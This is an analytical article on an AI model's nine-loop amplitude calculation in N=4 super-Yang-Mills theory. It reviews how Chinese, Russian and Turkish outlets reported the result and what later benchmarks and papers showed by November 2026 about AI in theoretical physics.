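Even if the six-loop term had a coefficient as large as 100, it would be only about an eighth of the uncertainty in the best measurement, 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, and too small for experimenters to detect yet. Claude could not simply reuse its bootstrap method to calculate the term, because that method depends on the short alphabet of the simplified theory. Independently recalculating the five loops that physicists already have would be more useful for comparison with experiment than calculating a sixth.

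## News reports and social media, checked against the announcement

Sabah's summary of Siegel was one of at least five news reports in the first five days, all of which retold what others had published. The first came from 新智元, a Chinese outlet that specialises in AI, which had a long article on the portal NetEase at 8:37 a.m. Beijing time on 26 September, six and a half hours after von Hippel's questions and answers went up on 4gravitons. The portal ifeng carried the same text three hours later. The Russian site SecurityLab followed on 28 September. 金融界's *Claude完成平面N=4超杨-米尔斯理论六粒子散射振幅九圈计算，刷新人类纪录* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance portal, appeared late that evening. The Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, put 张's article online two hours later.

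These reports draw mostly on the guest post, Dixon's comments and von Hippel's blog, and some seem to draw on each other, so they are not independent accounts of the event. Both 新智元 and 金融界 call Yang-Mills theory the cornerstone of all modern particle physics, and both describe any higher-order calculation in it as an extreme test of human brainpower. The 金融界 item has a byline, but according to a notice at the end, an AI generated it from third-party data. The AI probably used 新智元's article or a copy of it, so the agreement between the two reports adds no evidence.

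According to the AI-written 金融界 item, Dixon had thought a direct calculation of nine loops too difficult and was surprised that Claude managed one. 新智元 and 张 leave out this useful detail. It fits his 2023 work with Liu, which reached eight loops through the form factor instead. If the item is right, Dixon, who held the record, had misjudged the direct route much as von Hippel had.

### What Sabah told its readers

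Sabah ran two paragraphs in its technology section. They mention neither Claude nor Anthropic, and they refer to quantum field theory without naming the specific theory used in the calculation. Siegel's name is almost the only detail a reader could have searched for to learn more.

The missing name also helps explain the item's worst mistake, the promise of more precise predictions to compare with experiments. The theory makes no such predictions, as an editor who had looked it up would quickly have found.

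Sabah also attributes the difficulty of such calculations to their thousands of complicated terms. The nine-loop amplitude has more than 30 billion terms on a two-dimensional surface alone, so "thousands" is too low by a factor of millions. This error understates the achievement although the other errors overstate it, which suggests haste more than a wish to exaggerate.

The Sabah item's conclusion, that the result is a sign that AI can solve hard mathematical problems in physics and do more than imitate existing data, is more reasonable. Claude did produce billions of coefficients that were in no earlier file, but it got them by applying published rules, which the item doesn't mention.

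### Little notice from the international press

No large international news organisation or major science magazine seems to have covered the result. Siegel's column in Big Think was the most prominent independent article in English.

Editors were interested in Claude. In August, Anthropic had announced a paper by an unreleased version of the model on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was then no closer to a proof, but that the AI had made its first major advance on the subject.

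The magazine Physics World had also covered Claude in 2026, in *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, an article on the result by Parisi and his colleague Francesco Zamponi. Claude's first attempt followed an essentially correct path but contained minor errors, which took several rounds of refinement to remove. Zamponi told the magazine that the "core intuition" was nevertheless the AI's. He and his colleagues had spent years looking for something complicated, such as a hidden symmetry, but the answer was much simpler. The proof connects their abstract but rigorous theory with a more concrete one that Matthieu Wyart's group in Lausanne had developed at the same time.

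Both stories had news hooks that the nine-loop amplitude lacked. An editor could put a million-dollar problem in one headline and a Nobel laureate in the other, and Zamponi could describe an idea that his team had missed. A general reader would need several sentences to understand a result about the "six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory", including the awkward fact that the theory does not describe nature.

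The timing was also bad, because OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result had appeared less than three weeks earlier, and a journalist who had just written about AI solving a Millennium problem would have found a smaller result hard to sell. Von Hippel was an obvious person to write the story for New Scientist or Quanta, where he had published that summer, but he could hardly offer either magazine a news report because he had set the challenge and taken a fee from Anthropic.

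### Why Chen Ning Yang's name mattered in China

The Chinese outlet 新智元 said in its headline that Claude had taken on a nine-loop problem "based on Yang Chen-Ning's theory", and in its fourth paragraph it reminded readers that the great physicist is the Yang in Yang-Mills. 金融界 made the same point in its second paragraph. 张 mentioned Yang only when giving the background to the theory.

Yang was born in Hefei in 1922. In 1957 he and Tsung-Dao Lee became the first Chinese Nobel laureates, for their work on how the weak force distinguishes left from right. He spent most of his career in the United States, moved back to Beijing in his eighties and died there in October 2025, aged 103. When Anthropic announced its result less than a year later, many Chinese readers who had never heard of a scattering amplitude knew who he was.

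The connection to Yang's theory is real but distant. Lars Brink, John Schwarz and Joël Scherk constructed the version with four supersymmetries only in 1977, and the bootstrap came decades later. Almost every calculation for the LHC could equally be said to be based on Yang's theory, because QCD is also a Yang-Mills theory. It is also wrong to describe any higher-order calculation in Yang-Mills theory as an extreme test of the human brain, because software routinely does one-loop calculations in QCD.

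Chinese outlets had a second reason to take an interest, since Song He's group in Beijing had published nine-loop data first. 新智元 presents this as a dramatic twist and lists He's achievements. 金融界 does not mention the group, and neither does the Science and Technology Daily, which is surprising for a national science newspaper.

Omitting the Beijing group affects national pride, but it also affects the main claim in both reports, that Claude advanced the human record from eight loops to nine. By 25 September, anyone could already download most of a nine-loop amplitude. Eight loops was still the record for people working without an LLM, but readers need to know about the Beijing group to see that this qualification matters.

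### The main claims compared

The table compares four of the reports with the account that best fits the announcement, von Hippel's blog and the published data. It omits Sabah's report because that report gives no cost, duration, date for the old record or name of a checker.

| Claim | Best account | 新智元 | SecurityLab | 金融界 | 张 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000–2,000 per route, a few thousand in all | Correct in the text, but ends on "$100" | Correct | A few thousand dollars | Correct |
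| Length of the run | Several days, including about a week of computing for one route | Correct | Correct | Several days | Several days |
| Supervision | One sentence to start, then short messages | "One prompt", but prints a second message | "Independently" in the headline, "almost independently" in the text | One prompt, almost no intervention | One prompt, then progress reports |
| Age of the old record | Three years | Correct | Correct | Gives no date | Correct in the article, twelve years in the editor's note |
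| Who checked | Dixon, over two weeks | Correct | Describes the two routes and a test at eight loops | Dixon | Dixon |
| New physics | No | Calls the theory a toy model, but compares the result to AlphaGo | No new theory or method | Does not discuss it | No, according to the editor's note |

Most of the entries are right, and the mistakes tend to be in headlines, slogans and comments rather than in the reporting. SecurityLab is the most careful of the four. It says that the theory does not describe electrons, protons or other observed particles, and that the experiment does not show an AI inventing a theory or finding an unknown method. It also mentions He's group and the limited part AI played there. But its headline drops the word "almost" and says Claude solved the problem on its own.

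The phrase "one prompt" accurately describes how the run began, but it can mislead readers into thinking that nobody looked at the work until it was finished. The researchers had asked for a report every four to six hours, or 20 to 30 reports over five days. Each report gave someone a chance to correct Claude's course, though there is no sign that anyone did.

"Several days" also describes only the machine's part. Seven weeks passed between the challenge and the announcement, and Dixon spent two of them checking the result. In the guest post, von Hippel says his challenge was "beaten a month later", which gives anyone planning a research project a better idea of the pace. The headline of 张's article says "only a few days", which is slightly too short even for the machine's part, because the computing for the direct route alone took about a week.

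### The twelve-year record

In a comment printed below 张's article under the heading "Editor-in-chief's remarks", the newspaper's editor wrote that AI needed only a few days and a few thousand dollars to break a calculation record that had stood for twelve years. The article correctly reports that Dixon's team went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. The editor evidently mistook the twelve years between those results for the age of the eight-loop record.

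The eight-loop result dates from August 2023, so it was three years old at the time of Anthropic's announcement. A twelve-year-old record would date from 2014, when specialists had only just reached four loops.

The mistaken claim that the record had stood for twelve years suggests that physicists had given up or met a barrier they could not pass. They had in fact taken an average of 12/5 = 2.4 years per loop, and at that pace the ninth would have been due around January 2026. The wait for the ninth was also shorter than the roughly four years specialists took to go from seven loops to eight. Claude was the first to find the complete function, but the field was already making progress.

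The editor's contrast between twelve years and a few days is also unfair because people spent those years discovering, testing and writing up the rules that Claude applied. A fairer comparison would be with the time a specialist team needs to calculate one more loop using the existing papers. Nobody has published that figure, but it would probably be much shorter than twelve years, though certainly longer than a week.

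The rest of the comment is sober. It describes how physicists might feel both excited and worried as AI "knocks at the door", and predicts that the technology will change how they work as well as hurt their pride. But it adds that Claude worked within a framework that people had already built.

### The $100 figure

The $100 error appears in an article that also contains the right numbers. 新智元 gives the price of each route and explains that the $100 paid only for running the direct route's Python code. In the next sentence, it reduces this to the slogan that $100, a single prompt and a few days were enough to break through the ceiling of theoretical physics.

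Anyone who remembers only the $100 slogan will think the result was far cheaper than it was. The direct route cost $1,000 to $2,000, and the two routes together cost $2,000 to $4,000. The $100 figure leaves out the cost of Claude's work.

The difference affects who could repeat such work. Many students could pay $100 themselves, but a few thousand dollars usually requires a grant or a supervisor's approval, especially if the first attempt may fail. The slogan exaggerates how cheap the work was, though the true cost is still very low for a result of this kind.

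### Drama added in the retelling

新智元 has the most sensational tone of the five. In one heading, Claude "went on a killing spree", and the article uses a mahjong term for snatching the tile another player needs to win. But it also gives the most information about the run, including much of the best evidence. It is the only one to report that Claude reduced 1.85 million unknowns to 76,000, and it explains the bootstrap well by comparing it to a sudoku.

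The style becomes a problem when it misreports people's reactions. 新智元 writes that von Hippel's jaw dropped when he heard the news and that he wondered whether Anthropic had spent millions of dollars on computing, but on his own blog, 4gravitons, he describes himself as mostly unsurprised.

Another heading quotes the former record holder, Dixon, as saying that AI beat him to it but he is excited. The text below it quotes him denying that he is heartbroken and gives his reasons. He may well have been excited, but the text includes no statement from him saying so.

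新智元 compares the result to AlphaGo's first victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, saying that a machine had mastered a field that had depended on human intuition. The comparison exaggerates what was new, because AlphaGo became famous partly for moves that no expert would have played, whereas Claude succeeded by following the experts' instructions without error. A few lines later, the article quotes Dixon's remark about new physical principles, which contradicts the comparison.

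Its closing suggestion that low-hanging fruit may now be everywhere is more interesting. Neither nine-loop group seems to have needed a new physical idea, so specialists may have left other calculations alone because they look too laborious, though few will be as easy to check.

### The response on X

The reports contain little about the reaction on X. None of them gives the number of views or likes for Anthropic's post, so they don't show how far the news spread there. The only audience figure on any of the pages is a counter beside the date of SecurityLab's article, which shows 7,831, presumably views. The reports also quote no one from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

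Kyle Cranmer's post about being scooped is the only one by a named researcher. 新智元 describes him as bewildered, but the words it quotes are calm. He did not question the result or complain about how Anthropic obtained it.

Cranmer had only just found out about the result, but Dixon, who works with him on neural networks for amplitudes, had known since 1 September. Dixon therefore seems to have kept it from at least one close collaborator for more than three weeks while he checked it and waited for Anthropic to publish. During that time, a colleague could have continued working towards an answer that already existed.

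## Whether the September judgements held up by November 2026

In September, von Hippel and Dixon both concluded that AI can carry out a long calculation when physicists have written out the method, and that this shows little about whether it can find new ideas. One calculation was weak evidence for the first conclusion and could not test the second. By the end of November there was more evidence, including a tenth loop.

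### A tenth loop

Six days after Anthropic's announcement, 韩 (Han, 2026) reported in the China Science Daily article *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关* that Song He and his students Li Xiang and Jing Jirong had obtained the symbol at nine and ten loops for two amplitudes. One is the MHV amplitude that Claude calculated. The other is for the next simplest arrangement of spins, where Dixon's April slides had put the record at seven loops. Claude's result is still the only complete function at nine loops, since the Beijing group has only symbols.

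Once the group had its programs and input data ready, the nine-loop symbols took at most half a day. After further improvements, the ten-loop symbols took less than a day. Claude's direct route took a week on 96 processors. This comparison overstates the Beijing group's advantage, because the group was not calculating the complete function and, as Song He pointed out, had done a great deal of preparation. But part of the speed came from a new method. Li and Jing used symmetry at every step, instead of only at the end to discard candidates, which split the problem into smaller parts.

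Splitting saves a lot of work. Solving n equations takes about n³/3 multiplications, so solving k separate systems of n/k equations takes

k × (n/k)³/3 = n³/(3k²)

With four equal parts, the work is 16 times smaller. Claude had used symmetry too, on the form-factor route. The researchers in Beijing devised the method and used AI to do some of the tedious steps in imposing the physical conditions and to automate parts of the process.

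The group then used antipodal duality to obtain the ten-loop symbol of the form factor, which has 538,819,472,142 terms. That is about 18 times the number at nine loops, the same growth as from eight loops to nine.

Nobody seems to have repeated Claude's run or recalculated the complete function. Specialists could compare the Beijing symbol with Claude's, but neither group appears to have published a comparison, or even a paper on its own result. 张 had thought Claude's method needed a closer look, but there is no public sign of one. On 4gravitons, von Hippel had counted on other scientists to expose any exaggeration. Two months later they had exposed none, but they had not reported a close test either.

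*The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026), a set of lecture notes from October, still gives the figure as eight loops. So does *Bootstrapping the Full-Color Two-Loop Four-Point NMHV Form Factor* (2026), a November paper whose authors thank Song He. Perhaps this is because physicists prefer to cite a paper, and there isn't one for nine loops.

### Fifty unpublished problems

The best evidence on the first judgement comes from Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru. Around May, he gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published, so the model could not have memorised the answer. It failed, but according to Kagan-Kans, who interviewed him for the newsletter Understanding AI, it did well enough that he decided to build a proper test.

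*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind collected 50 problems from specialists, five of them about scattering amplitudes. They asked for the hardest problems people could think of, with answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors looked through their old notes, but more took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it enough to need a new answer. A world expert could typically solve one of the problems in a day or less.

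In one problem, the AI has to find the "Page time" of a four-dimensional black hole, which marks a turning point in how information leaves it. A published paper gives the calculation for five dimensions. The AI has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles the points where they become singular. Raju, a co-author of the paper, needed about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

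In September, Raju presented preliminary results in which leading models solved about 60% of the problems. When the collection was complete, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 90%. The team gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Its output attributed the mistakes to the human solutions instead. The experts checked their work and found that Astra was right in every case but one, which raised its score to 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, which was something of a trick question.

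| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list prices |

Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem, which Raju compared to the price of a coffee in Paris. If "nearly 90%" means 44 or 45 correct answers, then four or five of the experts' solutions were wrong, or almost one in ten. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of them, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day.

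The rise from 60% to 98% is an imperfect measure of progress because the collection was unfinished in September and the models had changed. Chandra and colleagues also ran each model only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some contributors had used AI to work out their solutions, so an answer could have leaked. Even with these limitations, the results contradict the view that AI can't do such calculations.

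The test also supplies something that the nine-loop result could not, an estimate of how often an AI fails. But it can't be carried over directly, since a nine-loop calculation is much longer than a day's work. Suppose a long calculation has 20 steps, each as hard as one of Raju's problems, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the answer. At 98% per step, the chance of success is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of such runs would fail unless the AI caught its own mistakes. GLM 5.3 did badly on a set of linked problems because it made an early sign error and carried it through. At nine loops, Claude could check its work against known limits, so it would have got much further with the same success rate per step.

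Chandra and colleagues cite the nine-loop announcement as their example of an AI agent solving a mathematically well-defined problem on its own. In the same paragraph, they write that agents have not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They evidently put the result in the same category as von Hippel and Dixon did.

Raju told Kagan-Kans that he slept badly for a couple of nights after he saw the scores, out of astonishment, excitement and fear. He does not plan a second version because his contributors had already given him the hardest problems they could. Anything beyond those would be open research, which he said is "not an evaluation".

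### Problems chosen to suit Claude

Raju's contributors chose problems without regard to what an AI could do. Matthew Schwartz instead let Claude look for problems that suited it, after needing 110 drafts in March to get one paper out of it. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic on 1 October, describes what happened when he "stopped fighting Claude".

This led Schwartz to build BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, and Claude found uses for the tools in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of these connections were correct but uninteresting. He had to bring in specialists from each field, who steered the work towards questions they cared about.

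His experience supports both September judgements, since Claude could do the calculations but needed people to tell it which ones mattered. It is weaker evidence of how much of science an AI can handle, because someone who looks only for suitable problems will have a high success rate. The nine-loop run has the same limitation, because Claude had helped to pick the problem.

Schwartz has also worked for Anthropic. He discloses in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) that he was a contractor for the company on that project, which used an LLM to recheck the calculations in thousands of economics articles. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about his enthusiasm, though if he had written his post to please Anthropic, he would probably have left out the uninteresting connections.

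Anthropic added two more calculations on 17 November. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026), physicists had set up the first more than 20 years earlier but never finished it. It concerns a model universe in which hot gas turns into a black hole at a certain temperature, and Claude showed that the change is still sudden when spacetime no longer has a definite shape. The second gives the exact limit of the simplest version of a technique for testing theories of quantum gravity.

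虎嗅's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, explains how Claude checked its answers. For the first problem, several copies of Claude worked through each step separately and compared results. For the second, Claude borrowed a method from the problem of packing spheres as tightly as possible, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Borrowing that method comes closer to a new idea than most of what Claude did at nine loops, but both questions were precise and both answers could be checked.

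### What physicists think AI still lacks

Kagan-Kans spoke to Raju and half a dozen other theoretical physicists, all of whom said AI was beginning to transform their field. Juan Maldacena, one of the field's most eminent figures, uses it to search the literature and do some calculations. A Turkish physicist had written on X that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand.

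Nobody could point to a major discovery in physics that was due to AI, according to 虎嗅's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the interviews. Daniel Harlow of MIT said one reason is that a computer can certify a mathematical proof, but nobody can certify a theory of quantum gravity, because it isn't even clear what the rules would be. He said most of his work is deciding what to do, and he may have done 95% of it by the time he has something to calculate.

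Karch thinks physicists have plenty of ideas but too few experiments. To observe the quantum effects of gravity directly, they would need a collider about a quadrillion times as powerful as the LHC. Built with the LHC's technology, it would have a radius of hundreds of light-years. No amount of reasoning by a person or an AI would make up for the missing experiments.

Schwartz considers the limits temporary. He expects AI to take most of the creative steps itself by next summer, and expects that a year later physicists will be unable to follow what it is doing. Physicists whom the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows estimate that their field is six to twelve months behind mathematics. Raju was more cautious and thought the present division of labour, in which AI calculates and people think, would last at least a few months.

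Chandra and colleagues write that when a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is still interesting, and that they have not found AI agents good at this. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrate on details that a physicist would find dull. The team admits that these are impressions it can't quantify.

For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, in which an AI has to read the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. None of the 26 setups passed more than 46 of its 168 runs, or 27%. The researchers read through the best agents' runs and found that the main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than gaps in knowledge or mistakes in carrying out the work.

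The contrast with 98% is striking, but it is partly due to differences in grading. Raju's team graded only the final answer, whereas a run in *FrontierPhysics* had to pass every automatic test and meet every essential requirement. An agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 88% of the time passes only 28% of its runs. Still, the kind of mistake the researchers found agrees with what Harlow and Raju say.

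The nine-loop amplitude does not seem to have come up in the interviews. By November physicists had larger results to talk about, and Raju's 50 problems illustrated the same point about calculation more broadly.

### Students and secrecy

The physicists interviewed worried more about students than about themselves. Young theorists have traditionally earned a reputation by calculating, and Karch believes they come to understand the concepts by doing enough routine problems. He does not see how they can skip that stage. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their 50 problems would have made good first research projects until recently, but now do only if everyone understands that the aim is practice. Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students until he can see what they would face.

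Song He drew nearly the opposite conclusion from his own nine-loop calculation. He told 韩 that students used to spend much of their energy on tedious technical work, but can now start earlier on the questions that matter. Jing had just finished his undergraduate degree when he joined the project, and helped invent the method that made the calculation fast. Song He lets his students use AI but requires them to explain in their own words which conditions they used, why they calculated as they did and how they tested the result.

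Jing's case shows that a beginner can do original work with these tools. It does not answer Karch's point, because Jing joined a group with years of experience and software to build on, and his undergraduate training was probably still mostly traditional. Nobody will know for several years how students who never did routine calculations by hand will turn out.

Karch also said that physicists with a big idea now have more reason to keep it to themselves, because a colleague who hears about it can set an AI agent to work on it at once.

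### A paper on quantum gravity

On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted a paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. He credited GPT-6 Astra with helping with several calculations and proofs over months. This work used about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that LLMs read and write. Astra had needed fewer than 38 million for all 50 of Raju's problems. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, shared the paper on social media, where some users announced that AI had unified physics.

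Jonathan Oppenheim, who had earlier criticised Hsu's paper with GPT-5, replied the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim 2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but writes that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity.

The paper uses canonical quantisation, in which physicists start from a classical theory and replace its quantities with quantum operators. One difficulty is that the order of operators matters. For a particle's position x and momentum p, quantum mechanics says

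xp − px = iħ

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and i is the square root of −1. In classical physics, xpxp and x²p² are the same thing. In quantum physics, xpxp = x²p² − iħxp, so one classical theory can lead to several different quantum theories. Gravity adds the further problem that only states satisfying certain conditions are allowed. Chandrasekaran solves these conditions classically before he quantises what remains. Oppenheim finds the classical part sound, but says there is more than one way to do it and the quantum theory will almost certainly depend on the choice.

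He suggests three checks for any such paper. The theory should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting its microscopic states, but Chandrasekaran calculates the entropy by an older argument that doesn't count them. The theory should have the symmetry of general relativity, which the paper assumes as an axiom. It should also reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small, but the argument for this relies on an operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

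Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to canonical quantisation and check the paper against them. The agents listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He acknowledges the irony of using Anthropic's model to referee work done with OpenAI's, and says he did not check every detail of the agents' work.

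He has his own theory of gravity, so he is a rival as well as a critic. But his main objections do not depend on the count or on his preferences, because any specialist can look for the missing operator. He is probably right that the paper does not deliver a theory of quantum gravity.

This is weaker evidence about whether AI can have new ideas. Chandrasekaran's acknowledgement mentions calculations and proofs, so the underlying idea may have been his. The case is more useful as a contrast with the nine-loop result. Dixon could test Claude's amplitude against equations and limits he already trusted, but Oppenheim had to argue over what conditions a correct theory should satisfy. Oppenheim expects more false alarms of this kind and writes that AI may one day come up with new approaches. He mentions the Riemann hypothesis and Navier-Stokes as recent successes, but not the nine-loop result.

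### OpenAI's proof about Yang-Mills theory

A month earlier, on 26 October, OpenAI had said that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists in four dimensions, meaning that it follows from consistent mathematical axioms. A computer could check this result. Physicists had used the theory successfully for decades without such a proof. The result concerns the first half of a Millennium problem. The second half, showing that the theory's massless gluons form particles with mass, is still open.

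OpenAI announced the result without publishing the proof. It gave the proof to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang-Mills theory, and he assembled a team to check it. The team released the Lean code on 10 November, after the computer check succeeded, and the 1,147-page written proof on 25 November. Its members acknowledged that they had needed AI to digest the code and did not fully understand the proof. According to 虎嗅, critics objected that the official description of the Millennium problem rules out the weak kind of existence OpenAI had proved, so calling the result half the problem was an exaggeration.

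Woit, who had reacted mildly to the nine-loop result, attacked the secrecy and called the affair a publicity stunt. Von Hippel was more sympathetic. In *Yang-Mills Exists*, on 4gravitons, he wrote that waiting made some sense, because OpenAI's earlier AI-written papers had been hard to read and judging whether the mathematics describes Yang-Mills theory takes expertise in physics. But he found it hard to argue against more openness, and suggested that the team release the Lean code first. He also thought OpenAI had gone to Gross to win the approval of a leading figure in the field.

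Anthropic handled its announcement better in this respect. Dixon had finished his check by the time the company published, and anyone could download the amplitude. Anthropic also let von Hippel tell readers that there was already a recipe for solving the problem. It was easier to be modest about the nine-loop result because no million-dollar prize was involved and specialists already agreed on what the answer had to describe.

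Lean checks every step of OpenAI's proof, which is stricter than comparing coefficients, though it can't check whether the definitions match what physicists mean by the theory. The whole argument was public after a month of complaints, while Anthropic has still not published Claude's programs or logs.

Many physicists were indifferent to the Yang-Mills result because they had never doubted the theory. Von Hippel thinks they may be underestimating the result. AI is good at mathematics partly because a computer can check its answers during training, so any part of physics that people can express in Lean should become easier for AI to learn. In September he doubted that technical skill could settle quantum gravity, but he has since pointed out that every theory of it is also controversial for mathematical reasons. Some physicists, for example, doubt that loop quantum gravity can describe a world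 like ours. If such a theory had clear axioms, an AI might be able to prove who is right, although only experiments could show whether the theory is true.

He wasn't sure anyone would try. He thought AI companies chose problems for publicity, as benchmarks, or because an employee was curious, and that settling an old argument about quantum gravity might cost more than any of these reasons would justify.
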